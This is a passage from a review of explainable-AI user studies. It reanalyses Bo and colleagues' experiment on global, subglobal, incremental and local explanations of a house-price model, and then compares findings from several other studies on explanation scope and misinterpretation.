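Bo and colleagues first measured how faithful each of the four formats was to three models. They then taught 160 people to use one format each and asked them to predict a model's estimates of house prices.

### Faithfulness on three datasets

The table gives the average gap between each explanation and the model, which was a random forest for all three datasets.

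| Model | Cases | Global | Subglobal | Incremental | Local |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices ($k) | All | 68.4 | 48.5 | 53.8 | 32.4 |
| | Typical | 54.3 | 35.1 | 41.3 | 26.9 |
| | Special | 107.0 | 85.1 | 87.7 | 47.0 |
| Heart-disease risk (percentage points) | All | 18.2 | 15.5 | 15.7 | 8.9 |
| | Typical | 16.9 | 15.3 | 15.3 | 8.5 |
| | Special | 20.0 | 15.8 | 16.5 | 9.4 |
| Fuel economy (miles per gallon) | All | 1.91 | 1.08 | 1.11 | 0.53 |
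| | Typical | 2.17 | 1.32 | 1.36 | 0.83 |
| | Special | 1.69 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.23 |

For all three models, local explanations had the lowest average error, followed by subglobal, incremental and global ones. Compared with global explanations, subglobal ones cut the average error by 29% for house prices, 15% for heart disease and 43% for fuel economy. Local explanations cut it by 53%, 51% and 72%. The small lead of subglobal over incremental explanations is clear only for house prices. For heart disease, the lead is 0.2 percentage points, which is less than the variation of about one point in each format's average between different parts of the data.

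Special cases, which form a minority subspace, were harder to explain than typical ones for houses and heart disease, but easier for fuel economy. Large houses also cost more, so the same percentage error is a larger amount of money.

The local figures overstate how well local explanations describe the whole model, because each explanation only had to match the case it was made for. For a house in the participants' tutorial with 1,500 square feet and a construction grade of 6, the model predicted a price of $336k. The incremental explanation gave $296k, the subglobal one $314k and the local one $336k. But the local explanation started from $396k and *subtracted* $18k per thousand square feet and $7.1k per grade. For a house from the screening questions with 2,800 square feet and a grade of 9, it would give about $279k, while the model's price was $645k. The experiment tested whether people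 who see many such explanations can still work out how the model behaves.

### How the experiment worked

For the 2024 experiment, Bo and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Of the people who took the screening test, 160 passed and 336 failed. Those who passed had a median age of 37, and 35% were women. Their median session lasted 96 minutes, and they received £9 plus a small bonus for accurate answers.

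Each person used only one format, since someone who had learned one might have kept applying it after switching to another. Everyone first learned to read the global table, because it was the simplest. People in the other three groups then had a tutorial on their own format. The screening questions came next, followed by 30 houses drawn at random from a pool of 50 small and 50 large ones. Each house took three pages:

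1. Participants saw the house's features but no factors. They used one slider to predict the explanation's output and another to predict the model's price.
2. The factors and the explanation's output appeared, and participants estimated the model's price again.
3. Participants saw the model's actual price and reviewed their answers.

The second slider on the first page measured sustained understanding, and the estimate on the second page measured supported understanding. On the first page, participants could also type factors from memory into the table, which did the arithmetic for them. For the first five houses, they answered extra questions, such as which feature had influenced the price most. After the last house, they entered the factors they thought applied to all houses, to small houses and to large houses, and then rated the explanations.

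On the second page, participants could copy the explanation's output, so supported understanding partly reflects how faithful the explanation was. Because everyone saw the model's predicted price after every house, people could also learn typical prices without using the explanations. Every group received explanations, so the experiment can show whether one format worked better than another, but not whether any format worked better than practice alone.

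### Speed and prediction

People with global or incremental explanations spent an average of 46.8 seconds on the first page. People with subglobal or local explanations spent 55.7 seconds, about 1.19 times as long (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 1.30). A chart caption attributes these times to the page that showed the explanation, but the definition of the measure and the statistical analysis both attribute them to the page without it. The times therefore measure how fast people worked from memory, not how fast they could read a table. Practice predicted time much more strongly than format did.

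The next table shows the average errors for the prediction tasks. The paper reports each improvement as "lower error", but calculates it as a percentage of the average house price, $589.8k. The last column gives the more usual figure, the reduction as a percentage of the less accurate groups' error.

| Task | More accurate groups (error, $k) | Less accurate groups (error, $k) | Difference as % of average price | Relative error reduction |
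|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the explanation's output | Subglobal, incremental (134.2) | Global, local (231.6) | 16.5% | 42% |
| Supported understanding | Subglobal, incremental, local (66.0) | Global (145.1) | 13.4% | 55% |
| Sustained understanding | Subglobal, incremental, local (172.6) | Global (270.1) | 16.5% | 36% |

The relative improvements are two to four times as large as the percentages in the paper. But the better groups were still not very accurate. Without the explanation, their average error was $172.6k, or 29% of the average house price.

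In the three better groups, the average error was 2.6 times as large without the explanation. People who learned from factors in the 2026 experiment by Bin Rawshan and colleagues did not have this problem, but they only had to choose between two classes, and the interface hid the explanation's answer during the tests.

The paper's findings table reverses the first result. It lists the subglobal and incremental groups as less accurate than the other two at predicting the explanation's output, but the text and the reported averages show that they were more accurate.

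This result is also surprising, because the global explanation had only five numbers, the same for every house, and Bo and colleagues had expected its users to predict its output best. People may have set both sliders to similar values, based on the prices they had seen in earlier trials, which could explain the result. This would have hurt the global group most, because its explanation's outputs were furthest from the model's prices. Each group was also predicting the output of a different explanation, so their scores on this task don't measure the same knowledge.

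Bo and colleagues had predicted a strict ranking of the formats for most measures. For speed, they expected global to be fastest, followed by incremental, subglobal and local. The comparisons they report instead pool formats that had similar results, and the pools change from one measure to the next. Choosing pools after seeing the results makes differences look clearer than they are. The formats still very likely differed, since the *p*-values were below 0.0001. But the claims that incremental explanations were as fast as global ones, and that incremental and subglobal explanations led to equal understanding, mean only that the researchers found no significant difference.

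### Typical and special cases

Participants predicted prices less accurately for large houses than for small ones, and the effect of the format depended on the size of the house. Bo and colleagues state separate averages only for sustained understanding of large houses, and one of those averages is wrong. They report that people with subglobal or incremental explanations had an average error $104.6k lower than the comparison group's, but they also give $104.6k as those people's average error, against $292.8k for the comparison group. An average error of $104.6k would make the difference $188.2k.

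The difference is almost certainly the correct figure, because the paper also gives it as 17.7% of the average house price, which works out at $104.6k. An average error of $104.6k on large houses would also be implausibly low, because the three better groups were off by $172.6k over all houses and did worse on large ones. If so, the subspace groups' average error on large houses was about $188k, and the relative reduction was 36%.

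It is less clear whom these groups outperformed. The sentence compares them with people given local explanations, but the label on the $292.8k average refers to the global and local groups together. On large houses, the local group ranks above the global group and below both subspace groups in the findings table. If $292.8k is an average of the global and local groups, the local group's own error was below that figure, and its gap to the subspace groups was smaller than the figure suggests.

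The overall results also suggest that the gap was smaller than $105k. Half of the houses were large, so a $105k difference on those would produce a difference of about $52k over all houses, unless the local group did better on small ones. But the local group did not differ significantly from the subspace groups over all houses. So it is reasonable to conclude that local explanations left people less able to predict special cases, but not that the disadvantage was as large as $105k. The stated margin of error, ±$13.0k, may also be unreliable, because the paper gives exactly the same margin for supported and sustained understanding over all houses, although a comparison limited to large houses uses only about half as many answers.

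While they could see their explanations, people in the local group predicted prices about as well as people in the subspace groups. This would be expected if the local group relied on the displayed output, which for local explanations was very close to the model's price. Once the explanations were gone, the local group had to predict the price of a large house from factors that had been different for every house, while the subspace groups had seen the same factors for every large house.

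This weakness mattered more in the balanced pool than it would in ordinary use. The averages in the faithfulness table imply that only about 27% of the King County houses were large. If the local group did worse only on large houses, its disadvantage on a typical mix of houses would be about half what it was in the experiment.

### Recalling factors

Accuracy did not differ significantly between formats for most of the factors people entered at the end. The exception was the constant, or "Adjustment". People with incremental explanations were $456k closer to the correct constant than people with global or local ones (95% confidence interval $271k to $641k). They were also slightly closer than people with subglobal explanations, but not significantly.

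The $456k advantage is substantial relative to the constants, which were −$1.04 million for all houses, −$697k for small ones and −$1.66 million for large ones. But it is hard to interpret, because not all the groups had seen the answers. People with global explanations had never seen separate factors for small and large houses. People with local explanations had seen different factors for almost every house, with constants that were sometimes positive, as in the $396k example. They had to infer a general constant rather than remember one, so their poor results don't show that local factors are harder to remember than incremental ones.

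It is also not entirely clear from the paper which answers counted as correct. The −$697k and −$1.66 million come from the subglobal explanation, while the incremental one used −$917k and about −$1.29 million. If Bo and colleagues scored everyone against the subglobal constants, people who remembered the incremental ones perfectly would have lost points.

People probably did not rely much on the constant when they predicted prices. The difference of $456k means that the global and local groups' constants were wrong by at least that much on average. Combining such a constant with the correct factors would have put their price estimates off by the same amount, but the global group's average error was $270.1k, and the local group was in a set of groups that averaged $172.6k. Either errors in their other factors cancelled out the error in the constant, or they estimated prices another way, such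 as by recalling similar houses from earlier trials.

Later research from the same laboratory avoids the constant altogether. Wang, Zhang and Lim (2026), in *Transferable XAI*, removed it because lay users can find it confusing. Their explanations start from the average prediction and apply each factor to the difference between a case and the average case. For the four houses in the example, the global formula 25 + 150*a* + 20*b* becomes

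440 + 150(*a* − 2.5) + 20(*b* − 2)

The two formulas always give the same price, but the 440 in the new one is the average price in thousands of dollars, which is easier to understand and remember than an "adjustment" of 25. If designers adopt this version, the only significant recall advantage in the 2024 experiment may no longer matter.

### Ratings

On a scale from −3 to +3, participants rated the explanations somewhat helpful (0.84 on average) and found it somewhat difficult to predict prices without them (−0.75). Neither rating differed significantly between formats, even though the global group's errors were more than twice as large as the other groups' while the explanation was visible, and everyone saw the correct price after each house. A designer who chose a format by asking users would have had little reason to reject the global one.

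### Is it the format or the faithfulness?

The subspace formats might have done better because people find them easier to learn from, or just because they describe the model more accurately. The formats differed in faithfulness, so the experiment can't fully separate these two possibilities.

A rough calculation suggests that faithfulness is only part of the reason. If the 100 houses in the pool were like the rest of the data, except that small and large houses were equally common, always copying the explanation's output would have given an average error of about $81k with the global format, $60k with the subglobal, $65k with the incremental and $37k with the local. The last three average $54k, and the people using those formats had an error of $66.0k in the supported test, almost as low as if they had copied. The global group's error was $145.1k, far above the $81k expected from copying.

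Perhaps the people in that group noticed that their explanation was often wrong and tried to correct it, but made it worse. The pool may also have contained houses that the global explanation described unusually badly. Knowing how faithful the explanations were on the 100 houses would help to decide between these possibilities, but Bo and colleagues do not report this.

The tutorials may have contributed too. Participants in the incremental group learned from theirs that factors for special types of houses could make the explanation more accurate, and that the output with these factors was closer to the model's price than the basic explanation's output. There was no reason to tell the global group this about their format. The incremental group may have trusted the displayed output more from the start, which would have improved their supported scores.

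### Who passed the screening

About 68% of the people screened failed, either because they could not read a table of factors or because they did not take enough care. The results therefore describe people who could already read such a table. This limits what the experiment can show about lay users in general, since a better table does not help someone who can't use any of them.

A more serious problem for the comparison is that people took the test after the tutorial on their own format, and the questions depended on the format. With subglobal or incremental explanations, participants had to decide which factors applied to each of four houses. They were told only the grade of one house, so the right answer for it was that they did not have enough information. People with global explanations had no such rule to apply, so their test was presumably easier.

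Suppose two formats work equally well and 100 people learn each of them. If 40 people pass the test for one format and only the best 25 pass the test for the other, the second group will probably predict better because its members are better with numbers. A harder test could therefore make the subspace formats look better than they are, or the bias could go the other way if the global test was stricter. Bo and colleagues report only the total number of failures, so readers can't check whether failure rates differed between formats.

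Zhou and Fishbach (2016), in *The pitfall of experimenting on the web*, found that people often quit online experiments at different rates in different conditions, which undermines random assignment. Excluding people who fail a test has the same effect if the test depends on the condition. It would have been safer to screen everyone on the global table, which they all learned first, then assign formats to those who passed and exclude no one after that.

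### A small and familiar task

The experiment used only one task, with four features and two subspaces. The incremental format had just two fewer numbers to remember than the subglobal one, so the experiment had little chance of showing that it was easier to remember. Its advantage might be greater with more subspaces, as long as most of the corrections were zero.

House prices are also familiar. Most people expect a bigger or better-built house to cost more and can use that knowledge when they forget a factor. Bin Rawshan and colleagues replaced class names such as "poisonous" with "Type 1" and "Type 2" to reduce the influence of prior knowledge.

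Participants learned their explanations over about an hour and a half. They answered the recall questions directly after the last house, so the study measured sustained understanding over minutes rather than days or weeks. With more time, people might learn the subglobal factors just as thoroughly, although Bo and colleagues suspect that the incremental format would keep an advantage because it takes slightly less effort. The bonus for accurate answers may also have made people study the tables more carefully than they otherwise would, a concern Wang and colleagues raise about the bonuses in their own study.

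### Incremental against subglobal

The experiment gives much better support for dividing the inputs into subspaces than for presenting the second set of factors as changes to the first. Incremental explanations did not significantly improve understanding or recall compared with subglobal ones, and they were slightly less faithful. Their advantage was that they saved about nine seconds per house, but that figure comes from comparing incremental and global explanations as one group with subglobal and local explanations as another.

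Wang and colleagues offer some indirect support for the incremental idea. They treat an incremental explanation as one of several ways to turn a known set of factors into a new one. For small and large houses, the explanation gives amounts to add to the factors, but for two predictions about the same person, they used multipliers. In one of their explanations, age counted 1.6 times as much towards the risk of heart disease as towards the risk of diabetes, while body mass index counted about the same for both.

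In their first experiment, published in 2026, 400 people learned about a model's predictions of either two diseases or two sizes of air-pollution particle. Everyone saw factors for the first prediction. For the second, each person saw either no factors, the first set again, a separate set, or the first set with multipliers. People with the multipliers were best at predicting the explanation's output for the second prediction, and did better than people with a separate set. The 2024 experiment did not find this kind of advantage for incremental over subglobal explanations.

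A second experiment, with 222 people, changed the features instead, for example by replacing body mass index and blood pressure with weight and height. Participants saw how each new feature related to the old ones. For health risks, this worked no better than showing them a separate set of factors, probably because there were too many relationships to follow.

In these experiments, the researchers improved on the 2024 one by including a group with no explanation for the second prediction and by correcting for 70 statistical comparisons. But their main measure was how well people predicted the explanation's output, not the model's, so a high score does not show that people understood the model. Wang and colleagues also left out the comparison between subspaces because Bo and colleagues had already studied it. They did not test their expectation that added amounts are easier to understand than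 multipliers.

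## Other experiments comparing global and local explanations

The 2024 experiment with four formats tested one model on one kind of task. Other studies have compared global and local explanations, but not subglobal or incremental ones, for models that label pictures, recommend papers or predict heart disease. Some results favour local explanations, some favour global ones, and many show no reliable difference.

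### Predicting how a model labels pictures

Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, explained an image model with concepts, such as "striped", instead of pixels. A computer compares the network's internal activity for pictures that show a concept with its activity for pictures that don't, and finds the direction that best separates the two. Each picture then gets a local score for the concept:

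(distance between the picture and a blank image in that direction) × (average effect of that direction on the model's output)

Averaging the local scores over many zebra pictures gives the global score for zebras. Local and global scores use the same scale, so people can compare one picture with the whole class. In a picture of a distant zebra, for example, stripes contributed less to the prediction than in a close-up, and resemblance to a horse contributed more.

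To test the scores, 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners looked at 40 pictures and predicted whether the model's top answer would be "zebra". All had basic information about the model and a few examples of its predictions.

| Explanation | People | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 69% |
| Global scores | 28 | 65% |
| Global and local scores | 23 | 82% |

Global scores didn't help, and may have done slight harm (*p* = 0.03 before correction for multiple tests). Adding local scores to the global ones raised accuracy by 17 percentage points and made participants agree more about what the model would answer. But no group saw local scores alone, so the gain could have come entirely from them.

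The local scores may also have revealed some of the model's answers. A score is large only if the concept changes the model's output for "zebra", so a row of zeros suggests that the model did not label the picture a zebra. For example, every concept scored zero for a picture of a cross between a zebra and a donkey, and the model did not label the animal a zebra. However, people who read the answer off the scores should have improved just as much on pictures that the model got wrong. On those 11 pictures, accuracy was 74% with both kinds of score and 68% with no explanation, not a significant difference. On pictures that the model got right, the figures were 84% and 66%. These breakdowns are only rough, since the no-explanation group's scores for the three types of picture (66, 68 and 65%) can't average 69%.

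The local scores stayed visible during the zebra study's test, so the result concerns how well people understand a model with the scores in front of them. In the 2024 experiment, people with local explanations also did well while they could see them, but fell behind on special cases when they couldn't. The zebra study didn't test whether the same would happen with pictures.

### What people believe and what they prefer

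In *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree*, Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues (2023) recruited 50 people online and analysed the answers of 49. Each participant saw five patients whom a model had classified as being at high risk of heart disease. The models were small decision trees, and the explanations were short texts. A local explanation gave the rule that applied to the patient. A global explanation gave every rule in the tree that led to a high-risk prediction and showed which one applied. One of the five explanations instead listed features by their SHAP contributions.

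Before and after reading each explanation, participants ticked the features they thought had influenced the prediction. The error in the table is the share of features they marked wrongly after reading. The ratings run from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree).

| Explanation | Error | "I understand how the model would behave for another patient" | "Uses more words than required" |
|---|---|---|---|
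| SHAP list | 0.12 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| Local, easier | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| Local, harder | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| Global, easier | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Global, harder | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.52 |

Global explanations appear to have caused far more errors than local ones, but the two formats were scored differently. Participants had to tick the features that influenced a particular patient's prediction. The researchers counted the features in that patient's rule as correct for local explanations, but every feature in the tree as correct for global ones. Someone who understood a global explanation perfectly and ticked only the features in the patient's rule would therefore lose points for a correct answer. The data had 11 features, so leaving out two that appeared elsewhere in the tree would produce an error of 0.18, nearly as large as the average error for the easier global explanation.

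Participants made more errors on the harder explanations in both formats, partly because of the wording. When a rule contradicted common expectations, the text used "even if", as in high risk *even if* the patient's weight is normal. About half of the participants or more then left out the feature that followed "even if", although the tree had used it.

After reading one rule about one patient, people were about as confident that they could predict the model's behaviour for another patient as they were after reading all the high-risk rules (the difference was not significant, *p* = 0.44). The researchers did not test whether this confidence was justified, so the local explanation may have made people overconfident.

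Sivaprasad and colleagues conclude that most people prefer global explanations, but their evidence for this is weak. They used a clustering program to group participants by their answers. One group of 11 people favoured local explanations, and two groups, of 22 and 16, rated global ones higher. But the group of 22 had only weak preferences, and sorting people by their ratings will always produce groups with different ratings. It is still reasonable to conclude that preferences vary.

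Surveys of students have not shown whether global or local explanations are better. In *Comparing User Perception of Explanations Developed with XAI Methods*, Aechtner, Cabrera and colleagues (2022) expected people new to AI to prefer local explanations, because these seem less overwhelming. Their 60 respondents, 60% of whom were novices, read about an AI that had assessed a student's application to graduate school. They rated two local explanations (LIME and SHAP) and two global ones (SHAP and a partial dependence plot, a curve showing how the average prediction changes with one feature). The partial dependence plot came first overall, followed by LIME and then the two SHAP charts. Aechtner and colleagues report that novices liked the partial dependence plot but not the global SHAP chart, while people with AI experience liked both.

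Matejová, Gojdičová and Paralič (2025), in *A Study Comparing Explainability Methods*, asked similar questions about a model that predicts diabetes. Their 25 students gave LIME the highest average rating for understandability, 4.2 out of 5, and the partial dependence plot, a global method, the lowest, 3.68. The ratings of local and global methods did not differ significantly, though a sample this small could easily miss a real difference. Five doctors also found LIME the easiest to understand, but they rated the partial dependence plot the most useful and trustworthy. These mixed ratings are a good reason not to draw a general conclusion about global explanations from either survey.

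### Finding a recommender's mistakes

Radensky, Downey and colleagues, in *Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems* (2021), studied a program that recommends computer-science papers. The program multiplies each term's weight (its factor) by how prominent the term is in a paper to get the term's contribution. The global explanation lists the 80 terms with the largest positive factors, and a local explanation lists the two to four terms that contributed most to the recommendation of one paper.

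In the controlled experiment, 30 computer-science researchers looked for two kinds of mistake. They first judged six recommended papers, half of which were irrelevant to the topic. They then ranked three new papers as they thought the program would. One of the three was relevant, but the program had placed it near the bottom of its list. Neither format, nor the two together, significantly affected how well people did on either task.

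Speed differed for only one of the two topics, misinformation on social media. People with both formats took longer to judge the six papers than people with either format alone, and longer to rank the three papers than people with only the global list. A possible reason is that the program had wrongly narrowed the topic to misinformation about coronavirus, and "covid" stood out in the global list. For the other topic, educational technology for a diverse population, the program overlooked papers on gender. The only clue in the list was that terms about gender were missing, which is harder to notice than a strange term.

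It is plausible that a global list makes errors quicker to find, but the evidence is weak. Only 22 people worked on the misinformation topic, and the comparison of times was unplanned. In a follow-up with time limits, no format made people clearly better at finding errors. The participants may not have needed an explanation, because researchers can usually judge a paper from its title and abstract.

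### Noticing unfair predictions

Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, asked 160 crowd workers in the US to judge a model that predicted whether defendants would reoffend. The original model counted being African American as a reason to predict reoffending. In a corrected version, race had almost no effect. Each worker saw one version of the model and one style of explanation:

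- The first global style showed the strength of each feature with plus and minus signs.
- The second global style gave, for each characteristic, the percentage of past defendants whose outcome matched the prediction.
- The first local style listed changes to the defendant that would reverse the prediction.
- The second local style gave the percentage of identical past defendants whose outcome matched the prediction, or described the most similar one.

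Workers rated the fairness of six predictions from 1 to 7. For two of them, changing only the defendant's race would have reversed the original model's prediction. Workers rated these two as less fair than the others, and the gap was larger with local explanations than with global ones. The evidence that the gap differed across the four explanation styles was weak (*p* = 0.07). The gap differed most clearly between the style that listed changes that would reverse the prediction and the style that used plus and minus signs (*p* = 0.02).

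This contrast makes sense. Race had a small effect, so it decided the prediction only for defendants very close to the borderline, for whom the model's average confidence was 52%. Someone reading the global signs could see that race counted, but would have to work out that this particular defendant was a borderline case. Someone reading the local list could see directly that a different race would have changed the result.

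The advantage may therefore come as much from stating the problem directly as from the narrower scope. Kaufman and colleagues found a similar advantage for explicit displays in their 2025 loan study.

The workers' existing views also affected their ratings. The third who thought using race in such predictions was fair, or were neutral about it, did not rate the original model as less fair than the corrected one. Workers who already trusted machine learning rated predictions as fairer when they saw global explanations. A summary of how a model generally works may reassure such people even when an individual prediction deserves scrutiny.

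### Deciding with an AI's help

Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, reanalysed data from two experiments in which a total of 242 people, advised by an AI, accepted or rejected loan or job applications. They compared local explanations, which showed SHAP contributions, with explanations they call "model-centric".

For the loans, this comparison was really between two forms of local explanation. The model-centric condition used Anchor rules, which researchers usually class as local, and *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, the original report of the loan experiment, describes how the researchers generated a rule for each applicant. Only the job experiment compared local explanations with global ones. The loans supplied 472 (44%) of the 1,066 decisions that Cau and Spano analysed for cases where the AI was right.

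When the AI was right, people with SHAP charts made more correct decisions (*p* = 0.03). Cau and Spano describe the improvement as about 6%, but their coefficients imply a rise of 8 to 10 percentage points, from 49% to 59% when the AI reported low confidence and from 73% to 81% when it reported high confidence. The AI's stated confidence therefore made more than twice as much difference as the type of explanation.

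They then measured over-reliance, the share of people who copied the AI's answer when it was wrong and reported low confidence. The effect of the explanation depended on need for cognition, a personality trait describing how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. The percentages in the paper's text don't match its table of coefficients, which gives the log-odds of copying the AI. In the table, people with low need for cognition who saw a local explanation have log-odds of 1.44 − 0.94 = 0.50, or a probability of 1/(1 + *e*^−0.50), which is 62%.

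| Need for cognition | Explanation | Over-reliance in the text | Over-reliance from the coefficients (job task) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Model-centric | 28% | 81% |
| Low | Local | 11% | 62% |
| High | Model-centric | 17% | 67% |
| High | Local | 24% | 80% |

In both sets of figures, local explanations led people who enjoy effortful thinking to copy the AI's mistakes more often, and the others to copy them less often. But only a small minority copied the mistakes going by the text, while most people did going by the coefficients. The two sets may describe different tasks, since the table uses the job task as its baseline and has no separate coefficient for loans. If over-reliance started at 28% for loans, the same coefficients would give 13, 16 and 27% for the other three rows, which is fairly close to the text.

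The opposite effects are interesting but rest on only 133 decisions and a *p*-value of 0.041. The original loan experiment, which included more types of explanation, found no significant effect of need for cognition on accuracy. In the job experiment, participants chose whether to request an explanation, so those who read one may have differed from those who didn't. *The Influence of Curiosity Traits and On-Demand Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cau and Spano, 2025), the original report on that experiment, concluded that traits and the option to request help influenced other aspects of people's decision-making more than the type of explanation did. It would be premature to follow the later paper's suggestion to withhold local explanations, when the AI is unsure, from people who enjoy thinking hard.

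### Why the results disagree

Most of these studies varied more than scope. The table shows what each one compared.

| Study | Local explanation | Global explanation | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schrouff and colleagues | Concept scores for one picture, always with the global scores | Average concept scores | Predicting the model |
| Sivaprasad and colleagues | One rule, or a SHAP list | All high-risk rules, with the patient's own rule marked | Picking features, ratings |
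| Aechtner and colleagues | LIME, SHAP | SHAP, partial dependence plot | Ratings |
| Matejová and colleagues | LIME, SHAP, Anchor | Partial dependence plot | Ratings |
| Radensky and colleagues | Two to four terms | 80 terms | Finding errors, ratings |
| Dodge and colleagues | Reversing changes, or similar cases | Feature strengths, or group percentages | Fairness ratings |
| Cau and Spano | SHAP | Anchor rules for loans, a global summary for jobs | Decisions |

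Only Schrouff and colleagues, Radensky and colleagues, and Sivaprasad and colleagues (for their rules) gave local and global explanations roughly the same form. In the other studies, a difference in results between local and global explanations could just as well be due to their form, such as a bar chart versus a curve. In the survey by Aechtner and colleagues, novices liked one global chart and disliked another, which shows how large the effect of form can be.

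The measures also test different knowledge. In the zebra study, every question was about a single picture, and the local scores described that picture. Schrouff and colleagues acknowledge that such a task may not show what a global explanation is good for. The global scores might be more useful to someone who has to say how the model treats stripes in general, or predict its answer for a picture without scores. Ratings measure something else. In the heart-disease study, they were nearly the same for explanations that produced very different error scores.

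Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, propose another reason after reviewing studies that disagreed about whether adding global explanations to local ones is worthwhile. In their account, global explanations help when people work with tables of data, because it is hard to see, for example, why a model predicts from someone's records that they will reoffend. With text or images, people can look at the source and judge for themselves, so an extra explanation only adds work.

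This would account for two of the results above. People could look at the zebra pictures and read the abstracts of the papers, and global explanations didn't improve accuracy in either study. But the survey's evidence is slim. Ziadeh and Knoche name only two studies on each side, and they classify one of the two that found no benefit as using numbers and categories, not text or images. They also cite one study as evidence of a benefit in one place and of no effect in another. The 2024 house-price experiment used a table of data, yet people with a global explanation made the largest errors. However, that experiment tested a global explanation on its own, while the survey is about whether one is useful as a supplement.

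The participants differed as well, from machine-learning researchers to crowd workers. Ziadeh and Knoche argue that experts in a subject can often judge a case from the raw data and so want to know how the model works overall, while novices depend more on explanations of single cases. Only 12 of the 41 papers they surveyed tested experts in the system's intended field. Students with AI experience preferred global SHAP charts, which fits a similar pattern, though their expertise was in AI and not in university admissions.

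### Showing both formats together

If global and local explanations answer different questions, showing both seems an obvious solution. Some participants in the zebra study said they combined the two by giving a local score more weight if the concept also had a high global score, so a positive score for "animal" counted for more than a negative score for "colour". This strategy is sensible, but the study had no group that saw only local scores, so it is unknown whether the strategy improved their predictions.

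Radensky and colleagues included all three conditions (global, local and both together). Before their controlled experiment, they ran an exploratory study in which 30 researchers spent up to 15 minutes improving their own paper recommendations. Half used the local and global formats in turn, and the other half used both at once. People with both formats agreed more strongly than people with either one alone that they could explain how the system should change to give more relevant results. The differences from global alone (*p* = 0.015) and local alone (*p* = 0.030) were significant before correction for the number of tests, but not after.

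Radensky and colleagues' controlled experiment did not confirm the result of their first study. They had changed the wording of the question, and participants no longer chose their own topics, so the failure doesn't rule out a benefit. But the first result concerns only people's confidence that they could suggest improvements, not their ability to do so. In the second study, participants were also asked to write suggestions for a software developer. This would have been a better test, but the researchers discarded the answers because people had misunderstood the task.

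A second kind of explanation also draws attention away from the first. In the exploratory study, nine of the 30 participants said they forgot the local explanations or rarely used them, while only one said this of the global list. Participants opened local explanations an average of 9.3 times when they had only those, and 2.7 times when they also had the global list. The interface probably contributed to this difference, because people with both formats could open only one local explanation at a time. The researchers therefore displayed the two formats separately in the controlled experiment.

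The heart-disease study also offers some indirect evidence. Its global explanations included the patient's own rule, so the people who favoured them were choosing both formats together over a local explanation alone. They accepted the extra length, which most participants noticed, but the study doesn't show that they learned more from the combined explanation.

When people have both global and local explanations, the two should be designed to work together. The paper recommender added some randomness to its local explanations so that people would see more varied terms to adjust. In the exploratory study, people who also had the global list wanted less of this variety and more of the highest-rated terms (*p* = 0.038, again before correction). They could already adjust terms in the global list, so they may have wanted the local explanations just to show why the program had chosen each paper.

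## Conclusions people draw that an explanation does not support

A person can read an explanation correctly and still draw a wrong conclusion. Suppose a counterfactual explanation of the fourth example house shows that 200 more square feet would raise the model's price from $710k to $750k. The owner of the first house might take this as a general rule and conclude that 200 more square feet would add $40k to her house's price too, but the model would add only $20k.

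People can also misread a global explanation as describing a single prediction. The global importance list for the example model was "area 150, bathrooms 10". The owner of the second house might wrongly conclude from this that area adds $150k to his price. Area's SHAP contribution for that house is −$100k, because the house is smaller than average. The 150 is the average size of area's contribution across all four houses, regardless of whether it raises or lowers the price.

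Both owners have drawn conclusions that their explanations do not support. People can make this mistake even about the house being explained, for instance by assuming that a feature with a contribution of zero would still have no effect if it changed. Most test questions in the research on this problem concern mistakes like this one, and fewer test whether people apply an explanation to the wrong inputs.

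### Questions that the explanation cannot answer

Researchers can test whether people draw conclusions that an explanation doesn't support by asking a question whose right answer is that the explanation doesn't contain the information. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Can Users Correctly Interpret Machine Learning Explanations and Simultaneously Identify Their Limitations?*, did this with 200 people in the UK. The participants saw explanations of a model that predicted a patient's risk of a chronic disease from measurements such as age, glucose and body mass index (BMI). The model was a decision tree for about half of them and, for the rest, a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability. Both models are simple enough to explain exactly, so unfaithful explanations could not have caused any of the mistakes.

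Each participant saw four types of explanation, each for a different disease and patient, and judged two statements about each one as "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". One type was a decision surface, a chart of how one patient's prediction changes with two features while the others stay fixed. People could use the chart to judge whether raising the patient's glucose to 135 would change the prediction, but not whether BMI and glucose were the most influential of the seven features, because the chart left out the other five.

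| Explanation | Scope | Form | Correct on stated information | Correct on unstated information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | One patient | Two-dimensional chart | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | Whole model | Bar chart | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | One patient | Sentence | 53% | 39% |
| Model architecture | Whole model | Tree, or equation with a table of weights | 50% | about 27% |

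The paper gives exact accuracy on questions about unstated information only for counterfactuals. The other three figures are estimates from its regression coefficients. All three are below the 33% expected from random guessing, so many participants must have drawn the unsupported conclusion rather than guessed.

People chose "cannot infer" for an average of 1.9 of the eight questions, although it was the right answer to four. If the estimates are correct, they chose it for about 28% of the statements they couldn't judge from the explanation and 19% of those they could, so they could barely tell the two kinds apart.

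Some participants may have answered from general knowledge. One unsupported statement about the feature-importance chart was that a higher BMI and age would raise the predicted risk of diabetes. Anyone who knows a little about diabetes would find this plausible, whatever the chart showed. The question is therefore a less precise test of how people read the chart, but lay users also bring such knowledge to real explanations.

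People who misread the feature-importance chart or the model architecture were more confident in their answers than people who correctly chose "cannot infer". The difference was not significant for the other two explanations. Part of this gap is to be expected, because someone who is unsure may choose "cannot infer" to express doubt. Even so, designers can't rely on readers to feel uncertain when they draw conclusions that an explanation doesn't support.

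Xuan and colleagues have only weak evidence for their conclusion that explanations that are easier to understand are also more misleading. Counterfactuals fit this pattern, since they were fairly hard to understand and people misread them least, but the model architecture was just as hard and people misread it about as often as the two easy charts. It is safer to conclude that understanding an explanation does not protect people from misreading it, because participants who did well on the stated information were not significantly better at recognising what was missing.

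### Separating scope from form

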